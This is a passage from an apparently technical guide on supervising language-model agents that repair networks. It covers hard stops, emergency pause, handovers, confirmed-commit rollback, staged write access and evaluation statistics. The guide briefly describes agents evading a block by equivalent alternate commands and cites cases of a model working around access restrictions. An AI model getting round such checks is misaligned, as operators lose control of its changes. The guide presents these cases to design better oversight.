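The software recognises protected interfaces partly by name. It looks for "mgmt", "management" or "loopback" anywhere in the name, or "lo" at the beginning, and the operator can add others. These patterns would also protect an ordinary link called "london-uplink", which does little harm, but they would miss interface 3 on the branch router even if the agent is using it to reach the router. A better check would look up the router's current route back to the agent before each change and protect whichever interface that route uses.

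### What the convergence rule blocks

The convergence rule applies when at least two critical anomalies appear in the same round of telemetry and show signs of rerouting, such as lost BGP sessions, lost OSPF neighbours or a surge of updates to the forwarding table. The rule is sound for a short disturbance because routers usually settle within minutes, so waiting does little harm. Waiting also keeps the agent from repairing the side effects of its own last change.

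In a large incident, though, these signs appear almost immediately and may last for hours. Tseng and colleagues write that in major outages engineers had to diagnose cascading symptoms under pressure, often while their own monitoring and remote access were impaired. An agent that follows the draft could not make repairs during much of such an outage. It would also have to stop under the rules on failed components if the outage cut its connection to the model or the ticketing system. Operators can therefore expect an agent to help in the worst outages mainly by collecting evidence.

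Smaller faults can also trigger the rule. One failed link can close a BGP session and remove an OSPF neighbour in the same round. If the link is flapping, the routers keep recalculating until someone shuts the link down or repairs it. The rule then blocks the change that would let the network settle.

The rule can also miss a real convergence. Suppose the software collects telemetry every 30 seconds. A link fails, and the router loses its OSPF neighbour at once, but a BGP session that used the link closes only when its 90-second timer runs out. The two anomalies fall in different collection rounds, so the rule never applies. The software could avoid this by counting anomalies over several minutes. It could also wait for a quiet period before allowing repairs and, if none comes, call a person and name the flapping interface.

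### Repairs that the bans exclude

Many faults are in parts of the configuration that the agent is never allowed to change. In the original payroll example, the cause may be a new firewall rule, and the draft bans changes to access control lists, which hold most firewall rules on a router. Restoring the filter that Rogers deleted, or the nine lines that Cloudflare's automation removed in Miami, would also break the ban on changing routing policy. An agent could have helped Rogers find the cause in less than the 14 hours it took, but a person would still have had to make the repair.

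The ban on dependent steps can rule out a less disruptive procedure while allowing a more disruptive one. The less disruptive way to reset a busy interface is to move its traffic elsewhere, reset it, check it and move the traffic back. Smith and Pai use almost this example to show what the agent may not do, because it can't reliably predict how the steps will interact or recover if one fails partway through. But the draft can allow the agent to turn off an interface in a single step while it is still carrying all its traffic. An operator could instead have engineers write the whole sequence as a script with a check after each step. The agent could propose the script, and a person could approve it as a unit.

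### When waiting costs more than acting

Smith and Pai defend this caution by arguing that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one. After a missed repair, the fault continues until a person responds, while a wrong repair adds a second fault. In the formula, this means H is usually larger than B, which puts the threshold above 50%. Their argument is probably right for most changes to shared equipment.

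A long wait for an engineer increases both the benefit of a right repair and the harm from a wrong one, so it doesn't weaken the case for stopping the agent when the diagnosis is unclear. Suppose ten of the 40 people at a branch can't reach payroll, and no engineer will be free for eight hours. A right repair saves 10 × 480 = 4,800 user-minutes. Wrongly shutting down the main link cuts off the other 30 people for the same eight hours, which loses 14,400. Acting therefore does more good than harm on average only if the repair is more than 75% likely to be right (14,400 ÷ 19,200). The threshold would be the same if the wait were one hour.

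The threshold is lower if the software can undo the mistake without a person. If it restores the link within five minutes, a wrong shutdown causes only 30 × 5 = 150 user-minutes of disruption, and the threshold falls to 3%. In practice the threshold should be higher because the undo might fail, but the case for inaction is much weaker when a mistake would not last.

The defence also fails when a wrong repair can do little further harm. If all 40 people are already offline, resetting the dead link can't disconnect them again, though it could still erase evidence or cut off the agent's own access. And when people can't call 911, as in the Rogers outage, each minute of outage that a correct repair prevents matters much more than a minute without access to payroll. An operator can plan for such cases by approving a few reversible repairs in advance. It should not leave the agent to decide during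 an emergency that the usual stops no longer apply.

### Keeping the stops outside the model

A prompt that tells the model to stop when the situation is unclear relies on the model's own judgement of what is clear, which is the judgement the stop is supposed to check. If the model has blamed the wrong cable, it will believe the situation is clear and carry on. A model may also work around a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude did this to reach data that required a token or a fee.

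A network agent can work around a stop without breaking into anything. If code blocks the agent from shutting down interface 3, the agent could get much the same result by turning off OSPF on the interface or changing the interface's address, and either request might pass the checks on its own. After a hard stop, the program that holds the write account should therefore refuse every change connected with the case, not only the command that triggered the stop.

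Smith and Pai are more permissive here. When a proposal breaks a rule, their software may return the reason to the model and request an alternative. That makes sense if the model has proposed a number outside the permitted range, but after a stop for ambiguity, it in effect asks the model to search for a change that the rules don't cover.

The checks can also fail. Smith and Pai recommend that an error in any check block the action. For example, if the software can't determine whether an interface is protected, it should treat the interface as protected.

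### Emergency stop and pause

Sometimes a person will notice a problem before it triggers any rule. Smith and Pai require at least two ways to halt the agent, each of which has to work even if the other fails. An emergency stop shuts the agent down completely. A pause halts repairs while monitoring and alerts continue, which is useful during planned maintenance. In both cases, the agent may not delay the person or ask for confirmation.

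Existing tools fall short of this, according to *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu et al., July 2026), another individual Internet-Draft without formal standing. It describes current controls as mostly binary. Operators either let the agent run or stop it by killing its process, revoking its keys or blocking its network access. Killing the process saves no record of what the agent was doing, allows no orderly recovery, and can't halt one kind of action while allowing others. Some software for building agents can pause and resume them, but only through the program's own code, and outside systems have no standard way to send the command.

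Stopping the agent abruptly can itself cause damage. If the agent has deleted a route filter and is about to add the replacement, killing it leaves the router with no filter. Killing the model's process may also leave commands waiting in the separate program that applies changes. The operator should therefore first block new writes in that program, then let it finish or undo the change in progress, and only then stop the agent.

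Wu and colleagues describe better controls in a companion draft to the problem statement. A pause would preserve the agent's state so that a person could examine it. A hard stop would end the task, with or without undoing its changes. Both would work even if the model were stuck in an endless loop. The system would also report accepting a command separately from applying it, and would report whether the result was complete, partial, failed or unknown. Otherwise, an engineer who saw only "accepted" might start work on a router that the agent was still changing.

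They also ask operators to choose what happens when an agent loses contact with the system that supervises it. The agent can stop its work and become read-only, finish the current action and refuse new ones, or continue under stored permissions. The last option keeps repairs going during an outage, but nobody can stop an agent that has lost contact. Smith and Pai would not allow this option, since they forbid repairs whenever the agent can't notify a person.

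### Handing the case to a person

A handover should let an engineer continue the investigation without starting again. The notice that Smith and Pai require must suggest next steps, but it need not list the causes that remain open, which are the most useful part when ambiguity is the reason for stopping. For the dropped BGP session, a complete handover might look like this:

```
Stopped:       14:20, two causes remain; agent is now read-only
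Problem:       edge-1: BGP session with provider A down since 14:02
Urgency:       fix before 18:00; provider B carries all traffic at
               70% of capacity and would fill at yesterday's peak
Evidence:      processor at 98% at 14:05 (router, read directly)
               interface log missing from 13:50 to 14:10
Actions taken: 14:09, reset session, approved by duty engineer;
               came up at 14:10, dropped again at 14:13
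Open causes:   flapping link: expect link failures before 14:02
               overload: expect high processor load before 14:02
Next test:     ask provider A for the log from its end of the link
Avoid:         restarting the routing process; 11 other BGP
               sessions are healthy
Full record:   case 4471
```

The urgency line gives a deadline and a reason for it, which helps an engineer with several open cases more than the word "high" would. The missing log is included because it is why the agent stopped, and the next test is a way to proceed without it. Wu and colleagues would also preserve the agent's full context and reasoning. That record is valuable, but an engineer who has just woken up shouldn't have to read it to find out what is broken.

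After a handover, the agent must not interfere with the engineer's work. Under Smith and Pai's rules, it may not retry the same repair unless an operator permits it or the problem clears and returns. The problem on a flapping link clears and returns every few minutes, so the second exception could let the agent retry the repair while an engineer is working on the router. Wu and colleagues would require an agent to hold a lock, with a named owner and an expiry time, before changing a device. The handover could transfer that lock to the engineer, who would keep it until closing the case.

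Smith and Pai restrict the agent to monitoring when it can't reach a person through any of its channels, but the channels they list include email and syslog, a standard system for collecting log messages. A log server will accept a message while everyone is asleep, so a successful delivery doesn't mean that anyone has read it. The software should wait for a named person to accept the case and try the next person on the list if that person doesn't.

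Handovers also take up engineers' time. Wu et al. warn that constant reliance on people is usually impractical given the speed and volume of agents' work. If an agent handles 100 tickets a day and hands over 30, at 20 minutes each, the engineers spend ten hours a day on them. Relaxing the rules for when the agent must stop would reduce the number of handovers, but so would fixing the problems that trigger them. If missing logs cause half of the handovers, the routers should keep their logs for longer.

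An engineer may also be able to hand a case back to the agent quickly by supplying a fact it lacked. Wu and colleagues would let a person correct the agent's information, clarify its goal, add a constraint or edit a pending change. In the BGP case, the engineer might reply that provider A replaced a cable at 14:00. The agent could then take that into account and resume its read-only tests, but writes would stay blocked until the engineer allowed them.

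## Checking the result of a change and undoing it

A change that has passed a dry run and a careful review can still go wrong on the real device. The operator then has to notice the problem quickly and undo the change, and an agent can fail at either step.

### One change, one check

In the approval request for the branch router, the agent wanted to disable interface 3 because the link was damaging 10% of packets. The software around the agent should handle that change in this order:

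1. Save the router's configuration, its operational state and the current readings.
2. Apply one change to one target.
3. Wait long enough for any harm to appear.
4. Take fresh readings.
5. Compare them with a prediction written before the change.
6. Keep the change or undo it.

Smith and Pai require their software to call a person instead of making the change if the save in the first step fails for any reason. They also limit each action to one interface, one routing neighbour or one protocol instance, which avoids the problem Rogers had in working out which of several changes to reverse.

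The saved state must be enough to return the target to its earlier condition. No saved record can restore a cleared counter or a reset session, so a strict reading of this requirement would forbid both actions. But Smith and Pai allow irreversible actions for the most severe faults. An operator should decide which rule applies before turning the agent on.

For interface 3, the prediction might look like this:

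```
Saved at 09:24:     full configuration of branch-1
                    interface 3, damaged packets: 56,611
Must improve:       100 pings to payroll: at most 1 lost (was 11)
Must stay true:     branch reaches the same networks as before
                    agent can open a new session to branch-1
                    backup link drops no packets from its queue
Expected to change: interface 3 and its OSPF neighbour go down
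                    backup traffic rises, to at most 60 Mb/s
```

A check that uses only a few pings can miss packet loss. If the repair did nothing and the path still lost 10% of packets, five pings would all get through 59% of the time (0.9^5). With 100 pings, the chance of losing no more than one would be about 0.03%.

### Checks that pass by mistake

A check can use a cached reading from before the change and so miss any service that the change broke. The code should reject readings taken before the change.

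Alarm software can also hide a remaining fault. It often waits before raising the same alarm again, to avoid flooding engineers with messages. Smith and Pai's default wait is 300 seconds, so a check for alarms one minute after a failed repair will find none, and the repair will appear to have worked. They therefore require the check to bypass this delay.

Some checks cover only the part that the agent repaired. Smith and Pai require fresh telemetry from "the affected resource", which here is interface 3. Once the interface is off, it can't receive damaged packets, so its error counter stops rising even if the backup link is down and the whole branch is offline. The check has to include the service that users complained about and other services that worked before the change.

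### Why 30 seconds can be too soon

BGP can take minutes to show that a path has failed, because a router may keep a session open until its hold time runs out. *BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006) specifies that two neighbouring routers use the shorter of the hold times they propose. The example below uses 180 seconds, the default in Extreme Networks' *neighbor timers*.

Suppose a router reaches its internet provider through a switch, and the agent turns off the wrong port on that switch. The router's interface stays up because its cable to the switch is fine. The last keepalive from the provider arrived 20 seconds before the change.

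| Time after the change | What the router reports | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Session up | The path to the provider fails |
| 30 seconds | Session up, last keepalive 50 seconds ago | The router is still sending traffic into the dead path |
| 160 seconds | Session down | The hold timer runs out and the router looks for another path |

An agent that checks only the session's status at 30 seconds will conclude that the change did no harm. With these timers, the session can stay up for as long as 180 seconds after its path fails, so the agent should wait at least that long before relying on the status. A ping through the provider would have failed immediately, so the software should also run probes early.

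Routers often detect a failure through mechanisms faster than the hold timer (Nokia, *Keepalive message*). A check should use the particular session's timers and detection methods, which a read-only command will usually show. A session that outlasts its hold time may still be unhealthy. *Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4) Send Hold Timer* (Snijders, 2024) describes sessions that stay open although the router at the other end has stopped processing messages.

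### Letting the router undo the change

An agent can't send a rollback if its change has cut off its own access to the device. In DeLong's *junos config commit question* (2022), an exchange on a mailing list for network operators, DeLong suggested committing a change and, if it was a mistake, loading and committing the previous configuration. Another engineer, Jay Hennigan, pointed out that someone working remotely may lose access after the first commit. DeLong answered that confirmed commits are meant for that situation.

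With a confirmed commit, the router applies a change temporarily and restores the old configuration if no confirmation arrives before a deadline. *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)* (Enns, 2011) defines this as an optional feature for devices that can hold a candidate configuration. The default deadline is 600 seconds, but the program making the change can set a different one or cancel the change early. The device must also restore the old configuration if it restarts before the deadline.

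By default, the router also undoes the change if the session that sent it ends. That protects against a lost connection, but it would also undo a good change that briefly interrupts the session. The program can instead attach a token, which keeps the change in place until the deadline and lets a new session confirm it. *Is there a problem with confirmed commits?*, a message on an IETF mailing list, points out that if the original session ends, its lock on the configuration disappears, and nobody can lock the configuration again while the commit is pending. Enns warns that without a lock, a restore can also remove other people's edits.

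The router's own software can add traps:

- Juniper's *Commit the Configuration* explains that either "commit" or "commit check" confirms a pending change at the Junos command line. An agent that runs "commit check" as a harmless validation would therefore cancel the automatic rollback.
- The Junos command line takes the deadline in minutes, while Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* gives it in seconds. An agent that enters 300 at the command line, meaning five minutes, gets five hours.
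- Cisco's *Configuration Replace and Configuration Rollback* (2011) describes a similar timer for its IOS software. It also warns that copying a saved file into the running configuration only merges the two. If the agent added a bad route, the route survives the copy. The separate "configure replace" command removes it.
- RESTCONF has no standard confirmed commit, though some products add one, as YumaWorks' *how to use the confirmed commit procedure in restconf* explains.

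A confirmed commit also covers only the configuration. It cannot reverse a session reset or bring back a cleared counter.

### Five minutes without access

Suppose the agent raises interface 3's routing cost instead of disabling the interface, so that the branch's traffic will take the backup link. Nobody has noticed that a firewall on the backup path drops all of the branch's traffic, including the router's replies to the agent. The program attaches a token, so only the deadline will trigger a restore.

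| Time | Confirmed commit with a 300-second deadline | Rollback that the agent must send |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Router applies the new cost and starts its timer | Router applies the new cost |
| 0:10 | Traffic moves to the backup path, and the agent loses access | The same |
| 1:00 | Agent gets no answer and cannot confirm the change | Agent tries to send a rollback but cannot log in |
| 5:00 | Timer runs out, and the router restores the old cost | The new cost is still in place |
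| 5:10 | Traffic is back on the main link, and the agent can log in | An engineer is getting ready to drive to the branch |

With the confirmed commit, 40 people lose their connection for five minutes, or 200 user-minutes. With the other method, the loss is at least 4,800 user-minutes if the engineer takes two hours to arrive. The router restores the old configuration without a diagnosis because it has received no confirmation, so it would do the same if the agent had crashed or the model had become unreachable.

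### Fitting the deadline to the check

The agent loses this protection if it confirms too early. If it had checked five seconds after the change, everything would have looked healthy. The router would have accepted the confirmation, stopped its timer and lost contact five seconds later.

The software should therefore wait for the slowest effect that it needs to see, and the deadline has to leave room for the whole check:

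deadline > waiting time + time to take and compare readings + safety margin

For a change that could affect a BGP session with a 180-second hold time, the software might wait 180 seconds, spend 60 seconds on readings and keep 45 seconds in reserve, for a total of 285 seconds. That fits within a 300-second deadline. With a 120-second deadline, the router would undo every such change, good or bad, before the check finished. If the readings came from a system that polls every five minutes, even 300 seconds would be too short.

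A longer deadline means a longer outage when the agent loses access. With a 600-second deadline in the branch example, 40 people would be offline for ten minutes instead of five. The deadline matters less while the agent can still reach the router, because it can run a ping test after 30 seconds and cancel the change at once if the test fails.

Juniper notes that a program can postpone the rollback indefinitely by sending the temporary commit again before each deadline. An agent that keeps getting unclear readings might do this, so the code should cap the total delay. If the cap is reached without a clear result, it is usually safest to let the timer run out so that the change is rolled back.

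Ordinary code, not the model, should compare the readings with the prediction and confirm the change. The code should open a new session for the check, because an existing connection can survive a change that blocks new ones. If a reviewer has to confirm each change, the deadline has to allow time for that too.

Some problems appear only later, such as when traffic peaks in the evening. Junos can keep up to 49 earlier configurations, and Smith and Pai recommend keeping saved states for at least 365 days by default. After a few days, however, restoring a whole configuration could also remove other people's work, so an engineer should reverse only the lines the agent changed.

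### When a rollback does the damage

Smith and Pai require a rollback when a repair fails to help or when the target gets worse at any level of severity. Elsewhere they count only regressions of "warning" severity or above, which would ignore the mildest problems. Under either rule, a misread measurement can trigger the rollback of a successful repair.

Suppose the software saves the damaged-packet total of 56,611 at 09:24 and disables interface 3 at 09:25. The faulty link damages another 700 packets in that minute, so the total stops at 57,311. At 09:29 the software checks the total again, finds it higher than the saved value and concludes that the fault has grown worse. It turns the interface back on, which returns the branch's traffic to a link that damages one packet in ten. Two readings taken after the change would have shown that the total was no longer rising.

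The software can also misclassify the intended effect of a change as harm. Disabling interface 3 takes down its OSPF neighbour and sends more traffic over the backup link, and a program that compares each reading with a learned baseline may report both as new faults. The prediction therefore lists the changes that the agent expects. The list should be specific, because almost any fault would match an entry such as "some disruption".

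Broader checks catch more damage but also raise more false alarms. If the software compares 200 readings after each change, and each reading has a 0.5% chance of worsening for an unrelated reason, at least one will worsen 63% of the time (1 − 0.995^200). Rolling back whenever any reading worsens would then undo most good repairs. The software should repeat a doubtful reading before acting on it, as long as users can still work. If the branch has gone offline, the software should undo the change immediately.

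A rollback can cause an outage if the network has changed since the agent's original change. While the branch is using the backup link, an engineer might unplug interface 3 to replace its cable. If the software then restores the old routing cost or shuts down the backup, the branch could be left with no working path. Before a rollback, the code should check that the old path still works and that nobody else has changed the router. A router's own timer doesn't make these checks, so engineers should leave the old path alone until the agent has confirmed the change.

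Smith and Pai's rules also conflict when a bad change closes a BGP session and removes an OSPF neighbour at the same time. This triggers their ban on repairs during convergence, yet the rules require the software to roll back the change. Smith and Pai do not explain which rule takes priority. If the agent's own change caused the disturbance, undoing it is usually the better choice. Operators should also exempt rollbacks from the limit of five repairs an hour, because the software might otherwise be unable to undo the fifth.

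### What a rollback cannot restore

A rollback restores settings, but not the traffic that the router dropped before it. At 60 Mb/s, a link carries 2.25 gigabytes in five minutes. Programs will resend much of that, but phone calls will have ended, and a payroll run may have stopped halfway through.

A change may also erase evidence of the original fault. Clearing counters removes some of it, and logs can be lost too. Many routers keep only a limited number of log messages, so the new messages generated during convergence can replace the entries that would have explained the fault. The software should copy the logs elsewhere before the change.

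A rollback may restore the old configuration minutes before it restores service. When a BGP session's hold timer runs out, the router deletes every route it learned through that session, as Taylor (2011) made explicit in a correction to the standard in *RFC Errata*. After the rollback, the neighbours have to reconnect and exchange those routes again. A check during that time could wrongly indicate that the rollback failed.

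Undoing a change on one device does not always undo its effects on others. If a bad filter lets through far more routes than a neighbour allows, the neighbour may close the session and keep it closed until somebody there turns it back on. The session will then stay down even after the agent restores its own filter. Smith and Pai's software checks and restores only the target device, so it could miss this.

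### Meta's outage of October 2021

One of the best-known outages in which engineers lost the access they needed to repair a change happened at Facebook (now Meta) on 4 October 2021 and lasted about six hours. No language-model agent was involved.

In an account published the next day, Facebook (2021) traces the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that connects its data centres around the world. Engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update a router. During one such job, somebody issued the capacity command described earlier. A faulty audit tool failed to block the command, and it took down every connection in the backbone.

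The failure then spread through a safety mechanism. Facebook's smaller sites ran the DNS servers for names such as facebook.com. These servers withdrew their BGP announcements if they could not reach the data centres, on the assumption that their own connection was faulty. With the backbone down, they all did so at once. The servers were still running, but the rest of the internet could no longer reach them.

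Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres in the usual way because the networks were down, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. Their out-of-band access, a separate route for managing equipment when the main network fails, was also down, for reasons Facebook does not explain. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures slowed their entry and made the routers hard to modify even by hand. They could confirm the problem and restore the backbone only once they were inside and able to work on the equipment.

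A confirmed commit might have shortened the outage. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a conference talk for Meta, attributes the disruption to configuration changes on the backbone routers. If those routers had restored their earlier configurations after ten minutes without a confirmation, the backbone might have come back without anyone visiting a site. This is uncertain because Meta has not published the command. When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add.

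Restoring everything at once would also have been dangerous. Power use at some data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and Facebook feared that a sudden return of traffic could overload electrical systems and cause new crashes. Its engineers had practised recovering from the loss of a region, though never of the entire backbone, and they brought services back gradually. An operator with agents on hundreds of routers should plan for the same problem. If every agent makes the same bad change with the same five-minute deadline, all the routers will restore their old configurations together, so it is safer to stagger the changes and check the first few before the rest begin.

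## Deciding how much write access an agent should have

A rollback limits the damage from a wrong change, but an operator still has to decide which changes an agent may make. The cautious approach is to allow none at first, then add one kind at a time based on evidence from the operator's own network. *Impact of AI on Networking Engineers*, a blog post by the network engineer Ivan Pepelnjak, similarly recommends starting with read-only access, using device permissions to prevent accidental changes, and having a person confirm each action until the operator is sure that things work.

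### Four stages of access

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to advance | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reads telemetry and reports a diagnosis | Few wrong diagnoses on past incidents and live tickets, including tickets about healthy networks | Queries that overload a device (switch the agent off) |
| Shadow | Writes the exact change it would make, which nobody applies | At least 50 proposals of one kind, none harmful, most as good as the engineers' own repair | Repeated proposals for the wrong device |
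| Approved | Makes a change after a person agrees | About 300 proposals of one kind, none harmful, counting those that reviewers rejected | A harmful proposal that the dry run missed |
| Unsupervised | Makes changes from a short list without asking | None: this is the last stage | Any harmful change, or a rollback that fails |

The figure of 50 is a judgement, while 300 comes from a calculation explained below. An agent that tries to get around a hard stop at any stage should go back to read-only access.

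An agent can be at different stages for different actions. It might reset BGP sessions unsupervised but still need approval to shut down interfaces and handle filter changes only in shadow mode. Keeping a separate record for each type of action avoids the mistake Rogers made when it let earlier successes lower the risk rating of a different kind of change.

In the shadow stage, the software should hide the agent's proposal until the engineers have finished their repair, because they might otherwise copy it. Someone then compares the proposal and the repair with the confirmed cause. A disagreement does not always mean the agent was wrong, since engineers also make mistakes. If the agent proposed a different repair, the operator can try it on an emulated copy of the network.

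McGillicuddy, an analyst at the research firm EMA, points out that manual confirmation also lets operators track how trustworthy an AI tool is over time. That requires good records. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) calls for an audit trail that links each request to its inputs, validation results, actions taken and observed outcome.

### What to measure

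Suppose an agent handles 100 tickets in a month, of which 80 report real faults and 20 are false alarms about healthy networks. It hands 20 of the real faults to engineers and diagnoses the other 60, getting 54 right. It also wrongly reports faults in three of the healthy networks. It proposes a repair for each of its 63 diagnoses, and engineers find that four of those repairs would have broken something.

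| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-cause rate | Wrong diagnoses ÷ diagnoses of real faults | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% |
| Over-diagnosis rate | Faults reported ÷ tickets about healthy networks | 3 ÷ 20 = 15% |
| Regressions | Proposals that would break something ÷ all proposals | 4 ÷ 63 = 6% |
| Needless handovers | Handovers where the agent had enough evidence to continue ÷ all handovers | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% |
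| Time saved | 15 minutes for each of 54 right diagnoses, less 20 for each of 9 wrong ones | 630 minutes |

The last two rows also depend on the assumptions that engineers judged eight of the handovers unnecessary and that a wrong diagnosis wastes more of their time than a correct one saves.

Operators need all five measures because an agent can improve on one by getting worse on another. An agent that handed over every ticket would never name a wrong cause, but it would save no time. A single error rate can also hide a weakness. The agent made nine wrong diagnoses in 100 tickets, or 9%, but it reported a fault in 15% of the healthy networks.

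Time saved is the hardest to measure, because an engineer cannot investigate the same incident twice without remembering the answer. Alibaba Cloud avoided this problem when it tested BiAn, an assistant that uses language models to find the faulty device in the company's network. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the on-call engineers worked as usual while two others of similar skill investigated the same incident separately, one using BiAn and the other a rival tool. BiAn cut the time needed to find the cause by 20.5% on average and by 55.2% in high-risk incidents.

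### Replaying past incidents

An operator can gather much of the early evidence without waiting for new faults. In an incident replay, software gives the agent the ticket and telemetry from a past incident and compares the agent's answer with what engineers eventually confirmed. *Selector brings Git-based workflows and incident replay to network AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) describes a commercial version, Selector's Foundry software, which replays a customer's past incidents before a new or changed agent reaches production. If the move to production fails, the customer can reverse it in one step.

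Replay is cheap. BiAn cost an average of $0.18 per incident and took less than 30 seconds, so running it once on the 357 incidents in its main test would cost about $64 and take three hours. But a replay can give misleading results in several ways:

- **The answer leaks.** Engineers often edit a ticket after solving it, and the agent may be able to search a library that contains the final report. The software should show the agent only what existed when the ticket arrived.
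- **The records are incomplete.** An agent may ask for a reading that nobody took at the time. Alibaba's developers wanted BiAn to use network maps and event timelines, but the older logs did not contain them, so the improvement had to wait for new incidents.
- **Every incident has a fault.** Engineers had confirmed a faulty device in each of BiAn's 357 cases, so the test could not measure over-diagnosis. An operator should add tickets that turned out to be false.
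- **The agent has seen the test.** Alibaba improved BiAn's prompt using 80% of its incidents and tested it on the rest. Among the harder cases, the final prompt got 62% right on the incidents that had shaped it but 50% on the others.

Replay also covers only faults that have already happened. An operator can add new ones by deliberately breaking an emulated network, though Beckett notes that this practice "only ever covers the faults you already thought to inject". Replay also can't show what the agent's repair would have done, because the recording shows only how the network responded to the engineers' actions.

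### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent proposes 300 session resets and none would have done harm. Its true rate of harmful proposals may still be above zero. If the rate were p, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be (1 − p)^300. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

So the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation of this limit.

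| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the harmful rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 300 proposals is harmful, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the operator would need 473 trials in total, with no more harmful proposals, to bring it back to 1%.

Whether a 1% rate of harmful changes is low enough depends on the action. At that rate, an agent that makes ten changes a day would do harm about once every ten days. That may be tolerable for session resets, but not for changes to a core router. The operator can also compare the agent with its own engineers. If they cause harm in 2% of changes of the same kind, an agent below 1% would be an improvement.

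The calculation assumes the trials are independent. If one flapping link leads the agent to propose 40 resets in a night, those proposals are closer to one trial than to 40, so the 300 proposals should come from different incidents, devices and times of day.

A good reviewer can make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose the agent proposes 300 changes, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer rejects all ten. The other 290 cause no harm, which suggests a harmful rate below about 1%. Without the reviewer, the rate would have been 3.3%. An operator considering removing the approval step therefore has to count the rejected proposals too.

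The time this takes is an obstacle for a small company. If its agent proposes two resets a week, 300 trials will take almost three years. For a repair that can do very little damage, the company could accept a bound of 10% after 30 clean trials and keep requiring approval for everything else.

### Why a new model, prompt or tool restarts the count

The 1% bound applies only to the system that the operator tested. Engineers can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines and leaving the rest alone, but ACM Queue explains that this is harder with machine-learning systems, whose answers depend heavily on their training data. A new model may perform better on average and still fail on a fault that the old one handled well.

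With the same prompts and the same 357 incidents, BiAn's accuracy ranged from 93.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 95.7% with Llama 3.1, or from about 24 wrong answers to about 15. In production, Alibaba always used the latest version of its own Qwen models, so the 95.5% accuracy from its main test, which used Qwen2.5, does not strictly apply to the versions its engineers used later.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect whether an agent acts. Asking BiAn to explain its answers did not affect its accuracy, but it made the scores more decisive. In one example, the top device's score rose from 0.5 to 0.7. If an operator let an agent act on any score above 0.6, that edit alone would have led the agent to change a production router instead of handing the incident over to a person. A new tool can have a similar effect, for example by reporting a counter in different units.

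After any such change, the operator should rerun the replays, return the agent to the shadow stage and restart the live count at zero. If every minor edit triggered this reset, the agent might never advance, so it makes sense to release edits in batches. An operator who rents a model should also ask the provider for a fixed version, because an unannounced update would invalidate the old evidence without the operator knowing.

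### BiAn and other systems in production

BiAn is probably the best-documented language-model system for diagnosing faults in a large production network. Alibaba had used it for ten months by the time of the paper. During an incident, an older monitoring system selects about six suspect devices. BiAn's models summarise the alerts for each one, check for seven kinds of abnormal behaviour, and then rank the devices. If the first ranking is unclear, they also use the connections between the devices and the order of the alerts. The engineers receive the ranking with an explanation for each device.

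BiAn put the faulty device first in 95.5% of the 357 incidents, so it was wrong in about 16. Alibaba's existing method, which picks the device with the most alerts, was right in 86.3%. The faulty device was among BiAn's top three 99.3% of the time, which makes a ranked list much more useful to an engineer than to an agent that acts on the first entry. Alibaba's engineers handle 202 incidents in a typical week. If BiAn acted alone on all of them with the same accuracy, it would act on the wrong device about nine times a week.

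Wang, Zhang and colleagues write that applying a repair to the wrong device is tolerable in most cases. But BiAn's accuracy fell below 90% in high-risk incidents, where a mistake is likely to matter most. It also saved engineers the most time in those incidents, which is a strong argument for using it there as an assistant. BiAn assumes that each incident has one faulty device, does not yet handle link faults, and cannot find faults that cause no alerts.

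The developers first let BiAn's models plan their own analysis. The models often repeated the same actions or failed to stop, so the developers gave them fixed roles and steps instead. Alibaba lets software make repairs without approval, but that software follows rules written in advance. It fixes 2,377 anomalies in a typical week, nearly 12 times the number that reach the engineers.

Baidu seems to have had a similar experience. According to an article on besthub.dev, the company began isolating faults automatically after combining its conventional methods for locating them. It later turned to language models for more flexible reasoning and clearer explanations.

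*Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a broader system at Meta. Confucius breaks a network management job into steps with a fixed order and connects language models to Meta's existing tools. According to the paper's abstract, as reproduced by Paper Digest, it had been running for two years and supported more than 60 applications. It uses both Meta's existing network checks and its own to prevent regressions. Two years of use show that a large company finds such a system worth keeping, but not how often its proposals were wrong.

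There is much less published evidence about agents that make changes by themselves. In their survey, Bilal and colleagues discuss two studies of agents that carried out repairs or administrative work. One study tested a GPT-4 agent on 150 Linux administration tasks in a sealed environment. Bilal and colleagues conclude that neither study supports broad autonomy in production. They suggest limiting agents to a permitted set of actions, divided into low-risk ones with well-tested rollbacks and high-risk ones such as broad policy changes or permanent configuration edits.

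Microsoft uses agents on a larger scale for its cloud services. tianpan.co's *AI in the SRE Loop* (2026) reports that the company runs more than 1,300 Azure SRE Agents internally and that they have helped resolve over 35,000 incidents. The agents can run diagnostic actions on their own, but a person must approve any repair that changes production. The article argues that wrong diagnoses cluster in new, ambiguous and complicated failures, where repairs are also most likely to be irreversible. BiAn's lower accuracy in high-risk incidents is consistent with this.

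### What operators say they would accept

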